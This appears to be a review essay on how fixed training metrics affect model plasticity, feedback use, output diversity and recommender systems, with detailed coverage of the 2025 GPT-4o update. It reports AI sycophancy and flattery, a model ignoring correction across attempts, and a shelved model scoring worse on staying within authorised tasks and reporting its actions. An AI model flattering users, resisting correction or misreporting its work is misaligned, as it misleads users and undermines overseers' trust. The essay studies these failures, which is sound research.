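Growing weights can't be the full explanation. In the Vietnamese study, the 106-million-parameter model's average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while its probe results worsened. The 53-million-parameter model's weights grew during the first seven cycles while its results improved. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also counted nearly inactive units, and attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) whose attention was almost evenly spread or fixed on very few tokens. None of these counts tracked the loss at every model size.

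*Weight decay* is a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing it can give a model a worse prediction loss after its original training but better results after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the setting by prediction loss alone, the usual score for original training, could therefore pick the model that is harder to improve later.

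### Two copies with the same rewards

The language models in the Vietnamese study did not learn from rewards. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested reward training directly, using a design from animal psychology. In a 1967 experiment, pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them, by pressing a panel. The next day, most of the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn to escape shocks they could have avoided.

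The language-model version used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. In each play of a simple text game, each copy chose A or B twice. Before this stage, Schulz had taught the model to answer B then A. One copy, called *contingent*, now received a reward 90% of the time when it answered B then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other, called *yoked*, received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for starting with B. This stage lasted 64 updates, each based on eight plays.

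Both copies then learned a new version of the game with different letters, with a separate run of 32 updates for each of the four possible sequences. Schulz measured a copy's gain as its average score after training began minus its score at the start, so a head start didn't count as learning. The contingent copies gained more than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points. If control made no difference, the chance of all eight differences being in the same direction would be 1 in 128. The difference was 3.02 points in a replication with eight newly trained starting models, and 3.90 with a model about three times as large.

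This comparison alone doesn't show whether reward training helped the contingent copies or harmed the yoked ones, so Schulz added reference copies that did no reward learning but had the same extra practice on a second game as the other copies. The contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies. The 0.56-point difference is small enough to be chance.

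Here, training against a fixed reward left a model quicker to learn than a copy with no reward training, which is the strongest reason to reject the claim that reward training always reduces responsiveness. The contingent copies learned faster even though their policy was very narrow: they gave the rewarded sequence in 98.6% of plays. On two of the four new sequences, they started behind their twins and overtook them within four updates, so anyone predicting the faster learner from scores before the test would have chosen the wrong copy.

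Much of the benefit came from what the copies practised. Schulz trained further copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers, without the individual rewards, and these gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies. A second experiment fixed the answers in advance so that both copies in a pair practised the same thing. Both received the same number of rewards, but the rewards always followed the same sequence in only one copy. That copy later gained 8.67 points more than the other on a harder game, and it gained more in all 16 pairs. This experiment had no reference copy, so part of the gap could be harm from inconsistent rewards.

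The result is limited in scope. Schulz used small models and trained only some of their weights, for only 64 updates. In the first experiment, the updates used the exact probability of every sequence, so a copy didn't need to sample a sequence before training could reinforce it. The experiment therefore tested for slow weights but not for narrow sampling, which is the main obstacle in the three-option model. The benefit was also weakest when the new game rewarded the opposite of the old rule, the case that matters most if a metric turns out to be wrong. The advantage in the replication was only 0.61 points in that case, which could be chance. However, all the copies had kept practising that opposite sequence in their second game, which left less room for a difference to appear.

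### Feedback given in conversation

When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of the model's input for its next answer. This doesn't retrain the model, so the kind of plasticity that the Vietnamese probe measures plays no part.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a problem. If its answer was wrong, a second model with access to the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. The researchers tested Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and multiplication.

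Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Every model stayed below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using the feedback fully. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The feedback clearly helped. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

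For four of the tasks, an AI model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to a failure to take up clear and accurate feedback, and people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 96% of the time. The range of 62.8% to 100% covers only the problems that remained unsolved, which were sometimes few. The label also doesn't distinguish between ignoring good advice and being unable to carry it out.

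Narrow sampling seems to explain only part of the plateau. When Jiang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in each round, the Llama 4 models' answers became more varied but barely more accurate. It worked better to draw 25 answers and discard any that had already failed, but the models still fell short. The researchers also found no consistent link between the plateau and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. They did not compare models before and after any particular training, so they can't trace the plateau to a metric.

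Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report more favourable results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer once, either with feedback explaining how to fix the error or with no feedback. They repeated this with 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. The table shows how often the revision resolved the issue.

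| Model and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The figures in the second row come from the paper's tables, but its text gives 42.7% and 77.9%. An AI judge decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. It agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so the last two rows are rough estimates.

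The two studies are compatible. One round of correction can fix many mistakes, while others remain after ten. An answer with a planted error is also easier to correct than a wrong approach to a competition problem, because most of the answer is already right.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also showed that a metric can miss this kind of improvement. For cases in which Gemini fixed the problem only when it had feedback, they asked a stronger AI judge whether the revision made with feedback or the one made without it was better overall. The judge preferred the corrected revision in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. In the rest, it chose the uncorrected one or declared a tie. Nobody trained a model on these verdicts, but a developer who did would often fail to reward the model for fixing what users had complained about.

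Models also improve when they try again without feedback, so a study that doesn't control for this will overstate the effect of feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, gave open models up to ten attempts at problems in four areas. Retrying without feedback raised average accuracy on olympiad mathematics by 20.7 points. Across the four areas, feedback from the best available teacher for each model added another 9.2 to 16.6 points, while feedback that models wrote for themselves added little on average.

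Recent models vary widely in how they respond to feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them and had an AI model assess 842 revisions. It judged that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. On coding problems, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its failed answer unchanged in 48% of revisions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Some changed answers still failed to address the feedback. In one case, GPT-5.2 was instructed to give advice on side jobs and decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. Told that it should have declined, GPT-5.2 argued the same case in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended.

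Yen and colleagues also compared how much each model gained from four extra attempts with feedback and from four extra independent attempts. The two gains were nearly uncorrelated (−0.08) across 26 combinations of model and test. Independent attempts help a model whose answers vary usefully, so this is direct evidence that variety and responsiveness must be measured separately.

### Which results implicate a fixed metric

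To show that a fixed metric caused an effect, a study has to compare models optimised for different measures, or the same model before and after the optimisation. The Vietnamese study makes neither comparison. It varied the size of the models, the length of training and whether the languages came in turn or all together, but it trained every model on prediction loss, which could itself be called a fixed metric because its definition never changes. The results therefore show an effect of long training. The studies by Jiang, Don-Yehiya, Cupiał and Yen and their colleagues test finished models, so they don't identify the cause.

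Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded a single attempt at each problem. They told each model to try again after a wrong answer and measured the share of its answers that were new. This share fell after training in every model they checked, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. When a model they trained themselves failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases.

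Low entropy would produce this repetition even if training had not changed how the model uses feedback. A policy that ignores feedback and splits its probability 90/10 between two answers repeats its previous answer 82% of the time, and one that splits it 99/1 does so 98% of the time. The comparison therefore suggests that the reward contributes to the repetition, but it doesn't distinguish narrow sampling from a failure to use feedback.

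Repetition also has causes unrelated to reward training. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models that operate software tools became more likely to repeat a command after it failed, mostly because the command was now in their input. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that models take up new corrections less well as a conversation gets longer. Attributing repetition to a metric therefore requires a comparison across training, like the one by Liu and colleagues.

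*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest such comparison for learning from further training. A model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics barely learned a second task that the original model could learn. The second stage also used reinforcement learning, so the cause could be either narrow sampling or weights that were slow to adapt. Together with Schulz's result, this suggests that the effect of reward training depends on the length of the training and the kind of task, though no study has varied these while holding the rest constant.

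Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding a correct answer on any of up to five attempts during training, with "try again" after each failure. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way solved 88.5% of mathematics problems within five turns, compared with 79.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.3% before either kind of training. When they also penalised repeated answers, the share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. These rewards were as fixed as the original one, but they depended on what the model did after a mistake.

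## Chatbots tuned to human approval

A program can check the answer to a multiplication but not whether a joke is funny or advice is kind, so developers usually train chatbots on people's approval for such requests. Approval is a proxy for quality, but people also tend to approve of familiar phrasing and of being agreed with, neither of which makes an answer better.

### How choices become a reward

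In the standard method, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives every answer a score, so that its scores reproduce people's choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If people pick A three times out of four, A's score has to be about 1.1 higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then raises the chatbot's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as in the three-option model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves, aiming at the same optimum.

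Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer without comparing it to another, so a reward model for these ratings has to predict the rating itself. The person rating the answer is also the person who asked, and only some users rate answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that excessive agreement probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

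Neither kind of reward measures variety. Someone comparing two jokes about coffee judges only those two, so the preferred joke earns the same score even if the chatbot tells it to all its other users.

### A preference for the familiar

People tend to like text that is easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and looked for it in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that a base model, trained only to predict text, found more likely. The researchers therefore write the reward as

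$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real value and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Putting this reward into the penalised objective gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

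When two answers are equally good, the bias causes training to raise the original odds between them to a power greater than one instead of leaving those odds unchanged.

Suppose a chatbot knows two equally good jokes and initially tells the more familiar one 60% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.57$, that joke's reward is higher by $0.57 \times \ln 1.5 = 0.23$, so people would choose it in only 56% of comparisons. If $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds of telling it to the power 6.7, from 1.5 to about 15. The trained chatbot then tells the familiar joke 94% of the time, and its entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.34. With a penalty ten times as strong ($\beta = 1$), the split would be only 65:35.

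The effect on long answers is probably much smaller than this example suggests. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to log-likelihoods per token, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If "per token" has its usual meaning of an average over the answer's tokens, the bias for a 100-token answer is a hundredth as strong, and 60:40 would become only about 61:39. The formula shows how a slight preference can grow, but only measurements of trained models can show how much variety is lost.

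Using AI judges instead of people may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges also prefer text they find easy to predict. Its main finding is that post-training, the training that turns a base model into a usable chatbot, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text the model prefers as a judge.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

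The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released copies from every stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these copies, all with about 7 billion parameters. Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

They used four measures of variety. The first counts distinct sequences of words. The second averages the distance between the answers' meanings, as represented by a separate network. The third tests whether answers contradict each other, and the fourth estimates the effective number of different answers.

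Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO on pairs, then reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

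| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened before it was trained on any preference pairs. Its 2.3 million training examples came from two AI models, and Karouzos and colleagues think that copying two similar teachers caused the drop. Instruct, whose examples came from more sources, still had plenty of variety when DPO began, and DPO removed much of it.

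*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After the full training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. This is compatible with the Olmo results if DPO removes whatever variety remains after the earlier training.

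The same methods therefore had different effects depending on the data used before them. But both lines ended with similar shares of their original variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that training data determine the collapse. In their discussion, they make a narrower claim that fits the table better: the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but not how much remains at the end. Even this claim rests on a comparison in which several things changed at once. Instruct's examples came from more sources and left out the written reasoning, and its training started from the Think model, not the base model.

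Another limitation is that the preference pairs came largely from AI models, and a GPT model judged some of them. The study therefore shows how preference tuning affected variety in these models, but not how much human raters' preference for familiar text contributed to that effect.

Instruct's supervised training started, unusually, from a model that had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and raised this to 62%. On the median task, it regained 40% of the lost variety. This is some evidence that training on examples can partly reverse narrowing in a trained model, as the three-option model would predict. Nobody trained the base model on the same examples, so it is unknown whether the earlier narrowing slowed the recovery.

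RL-Zero kept most of its variety, although training on checkable answers often causes entropy collapse. Both findings can hold because entropy collapse concerns token probabilities, not meaning. RL-Zero kept this variety, but its models were less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### Which losses matter

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On one coding test, less than a tenth of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tests and 83% on a test of following instructions.

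On story prompts, which have no correct answer, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories per prompt, while the final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge compared only one story from each model at a time, so it could not consider how similar a story was to the model's other 15 for the same prompt. The loss was also hard to see from the wording, because Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on this task while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

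Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were so similar because it reasons before answering. Making it answer immediately lowered accuracy on most tasks but didn't restore variety. They conclude that changing how a model is used, without changing its training, can't solve the problem. However, they tried only one such change, and *Verbalized Sampling* had more success with another.

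In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models of that generation for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of one at a time. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests, and they report that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Answers in the same reply are not independent, because the model can avoid repeating what it has just written. Even so, the result shows that the trained models could still produce many alternatives when prompted differently.

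*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme version of the same gap. When models were asked to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts the difference in logits exceeded 14, or odds of over a million to one. To restore the neglected options, a developer could ask the model to list them and then train it on the list.

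### Models that are more varied than their target

Post-training doesn't always leave a model with too little variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared models with the people whose answers the models were meant to imitate. They measured the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the joke example, it rises from $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ to about 0.88. Dividing the model's collision probability by the people's gives a ratio above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied.

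They tested four small instruction-tuned models. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, where they scored partial similarity instead of exact matches, both Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people had. Some of that extra variety may come from mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

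Further supervised training on human answers moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. A small amount of data could at first move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to that level on surveys reached a ratio of 2.2 on one of them before moving back towards 1.

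Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where $p$ is the target distribution, $q$ is the model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that imitates its target closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as the target. This applies to imitation, where the target itself contains the variety, but preference tuning has a different target. If people reliably favour familiar answers, collecting more comparisons will only measure that preference more accurately.

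### Keeping a second route

The studies so far measure variety but not whether a preference-tuned model copes worse when something changes. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, where they trained a small language model to act in two simple game worlds and a simulated online shop. Ordinary DPO contrasts a successful attempt with a failed one, so it does not reward the model for keeping a second successful route.

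Their method returns to a point partway through a successful attempt, tries other actions from there, and trains the model to divide its probability among all the actions that led to success. By default, it raises the original odds between these actions to the power of one half, so 90:10 becomes 75:25. Typicality bias raises the odds to a power greater than one, which makes them more uneven.

When the researchers replaced one of the model's actions during a task, models trained this way recovered more often than those trained by the other methods tested. This suggests that having alternative routes to a goal helps, but the same models also succeeded more often without interference, so they may just have been better at the tasks. The goal also stayed the same throughout, so the test measures how well a model recovers from an obstacle, not how it responds to a new metric.

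### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was strikingly *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

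OpenAI trains such models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

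OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The individual scores are the same in both cases, but the preferred answer changes and the top combined score rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.75.

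Before release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

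OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Lambert thinks OpenAI made an honest error in training and evaluation, and rejects the suspicion that it made the model flattering on purpose. He thinks researchers naturally trust measurements over a feeling that something is wrong, and that having hundreds of measurements makes it easy to believe nothing important is missing. He also notes that odd-seeming models are common. The testers were right this time, but it is not known how often they have similar doubts about good models, so one can't tell how much weight such doubts deserve.

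### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account three days later described changes to the release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B tests look good.
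- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- The checks before release include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

OpenAI later reported progress, based on its own figures for its own model. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, the share fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

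In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised tasks and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). So bad behaviour can now stop a release, at least when it shows up as poor scores. No public case shows what OpenAI does when a model scores well but still worries the testers, which would be a harder test of the 2025 reforms.

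OpenAI's later plan for handling harmful conversations has a similar gap. Georgetown Law (2025) describes its five steps as defining the problem, beginning to measure it, validating the approach, reducing the risk, and continuing to measure. Because the plan starts with a definition, it is poorly suited to problems that people have noticed but can't yet define.

Sycophancy persists elsewhere. According to Anthropic figures that the software developer Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский) describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.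 Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

### Was this metric lock-in?

The GPT-4o update clearly meets one of the three conditions, because the scores did not reflect the problem. The evidence for the other two is weak. The model's answers may well have become less varied as it became more agreeable, but OpenAI published no measurements of their variety before and after the update.

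The model was also not hard to correct. New instructions reduced much of the harm within hours. OpenAI then replaced the model with an earlier copy instead of retraining it, so nobody learned whether it would have been slow to change when trained on a better reward. Having the earlier copy helped, as it did for the AI tutor.

OpenAI's decision to release the model gave less weight to a correct warning than to metrics that did not reflect it, which is how lock-in could begin in an organisation. But once the problem became obvious in real use, the company reversed the decision within days and rewrote its procedures within a week. The company was slow to correct its mistake, but under the definition, lock-in would have required it to keep the model, or keep releasing others like it, after learning that the scores were misleading.

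Users' preferences may explain the persistence of sycophancy across the industry better than lock-in does. Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

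If people reward agreement, every new round of training on their approval will push towards it, even if each model could easily change. Lee also reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to merely agree cut the replies that endorsed users' delusions by 73.8%. These models could respond to correction, but a developer who judges the corrected version by users' approval may see its score fall.

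## Recommendation systems and chatbots that shape their own data

Users could see that GPT-4o flattered them, and their complaints gave OpenAI evidence of a problem that its scores had not shown. A recommendation system, which chooses the videos, products or songs that a site shows each user, can make mistakes that produce no such evidence. If it wrongly leaves out a video, users do not know what they missed, so they do not complain.

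### An item that nobody sees

Most recommenders learn in a loop. The system estimates how likely a user is to click on each item, shows the items with the highest estimates, and records whether the user clicked. Developers retrain it on this record, and the new estimates determine what it shows next. The record contains no reactions to items that the system didn't show.

Suppose a site has three videos and has shown each of them 50 times. The cooking video got four clicks, and the football and piano videos got one each. From then on, the system always shows the video with the highest click rate so far. The table shows the results after another 100,000 showings.

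| Video | True click rate | Estimate at the start | Further showings | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 9% | 8% | 100,000 | 9% |
| Football | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Piano | 12% | 2% | 0 | 2% |

The football estimate was right, but the piano video had an unlucky start and should be ranked first. Nothing in the record shows this difference. More data wouldn't correct the error, because another ten million showings would narrow the cooking estimate to within about 0.01 percentage points and leave the piano estimate at 2%. This is how the greedy learner got stuck. Testing the system on held-out records wouldn't reveal the error either, because those records also contain only showings of the cooking video.

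### Simulated shoppers

On a site with many users, variety can fall because each person chooses from fewer items or because different people come to choose the same ones. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, studied both effects by simulating two years of online shopping with several kinds of recommender.

The researchers began with the real Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people, treating each product category, such as vitamins, as one item. For each simulated purchase, the shopper had a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, of choosing from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the shopper chose from a personal set of 40% generally popular items, 40% earlier purchases and 20% items they had never bought. At the end of each simulated month, they retrained the recommender on the purchases it had helped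 to produce.

They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over the items and approaches 1 when nearly all purchases go to a few items. The table compares two of the recommenders, LightGCN and NeuMF, as adoption rises from none to full.

| Change with full adoption | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of each shopper's own purchases | −11% | −35% |
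| Variety of all shoppers' purchases together | −28% | about the same |
| Overlap between different shoppers' purchases | +110% | −33% |

With LightGCN, each shopper's purchases became more even, while the group's purchases as a whole became less varied. Researchers call this the *diversity paradox*, but both changes can happen together. If ten people each buy a different single item, and a recommender then leads them all to buy the same three items instead, each person's variety rises from one item to three while the group's falls from ten to three.

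Nearly all the recommenders produced this pattern of more variety per person and less across people. The exception, NeuMF, was also the most accurate at predicting purchases, so a recommender can be accurate without concentrating demand on a few items. Lee and Hosanagar found the same pattern in an earlier controlled experiment on a real shopping site, according to Barlacchi and colleagues.

### A second look at the paradox

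A few months later, the same group reinterpreted this result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), adding listening histories from the music service Last.fm and following variety month by month. At the end of the two years, individual variety was again generally higher at higher adoption rates, clearly so for music but only slightly for shopping. Within each simulation, however, it fell over time, with every recommender and at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gain is illusory, because heavier use of recommendations raises the starting level of variety, which the feedback loop then reduces.

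That conclusion goes too far, because the adoption rates they simulated include zero, where shoppers ignored the recommender. If variety fell there too, as their account implies, recommendations can't have caused that fall. Comparing different adoption rates in the same month isolates the recommender's effect, and by that comparison it still raised individual variety. A shopper could end up with less variety than they started with but more than they would have had without recommendations.

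The measure is also flawed because it covers only the items a person has already bought. Someone who has bought coffee ten times gets a Gini coefficient of 0, the most even result possible. Someone who has bought coffee nine times and tea once gets 0.4, so trying tea counts as a loss of variety. Repeat purchases also build up in a person's history, which can raise the coefficient over time even if their habits never change. The researchers found a related problem in the music data, where listening with a recommender called SpectralCF became more even mostly because people spread their attention over artists they already knew.

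The evidence for concentration across people is stronger, but it depends on the setting. For shopping, SpectralCF raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one sample of items with SpectralCF, coffee purchases were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of every other item were lower, in one case by 86%. The overlap between shoppers more than doubled with three of the recommenders. For music, overlap rose by 15% at most, probably because listeners had far more items to choose from and shared fewer of them to begin with.

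A simulation can show that a feedback loop is enough to concentrate demand if people choose as the model assumes, but it can't show that real customers choose that way or how large the effect is on any actual site. These simulated shoppers ignored price and had no brand loyalty. They bought as many items each day as the real people had, so the quality of the recommendations couldn't affect whether they stayed or how much they bought. Barlacchi and colleagues call for checks against experiments or long-run data from real platforms.

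### A field experiment with sleep reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform wanted to reduce late-night use, so twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers to go to bed.

The platform assigned 10% of its users at random to a treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the reminder videos' scores in those users' rankings. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Everybody else got the usual ranking. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

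Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% *more* late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. The effects lasted for weeks after the bonus ended. The table's figures for the campaign are slightly lower because they use weekly data.

| Week | Overall use | Late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.1% | +13.8% |
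| 1 week later | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 6 weeks later | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| 8 weeks later | no clear effect | +3.6% |

The study stopped after the eighth week, so the late-night effect may have lasted longer. The overall effect in the weeks after the campaign is less certain, because some weekly estimates are barely distinguishable from zero.

They argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it received little evidence of its mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system changed what it recommended. They call this *forced exploration*.

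A small model shows why ordinary data might not have been enough. Let $\theta$ be the share of celebrity videos that would suit a user best, and $m$ the system's estimate of it, which is also the share it shows. After a round of feedback, the estimate becomes

$$(1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\theta,$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feedback is more informative. Changing the feed costs something, so the platform does so only if the estimate has moved by more than a threshold. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.6, $m$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Routine feedback with $\omega = 0.1$ moves the estimate to 0.24, which is too small a change, so the feed stays as it was. A campaign with $\omega = 0.5$ moves the estimate to 0.4. The feed then changes and stays changed after the campaign.

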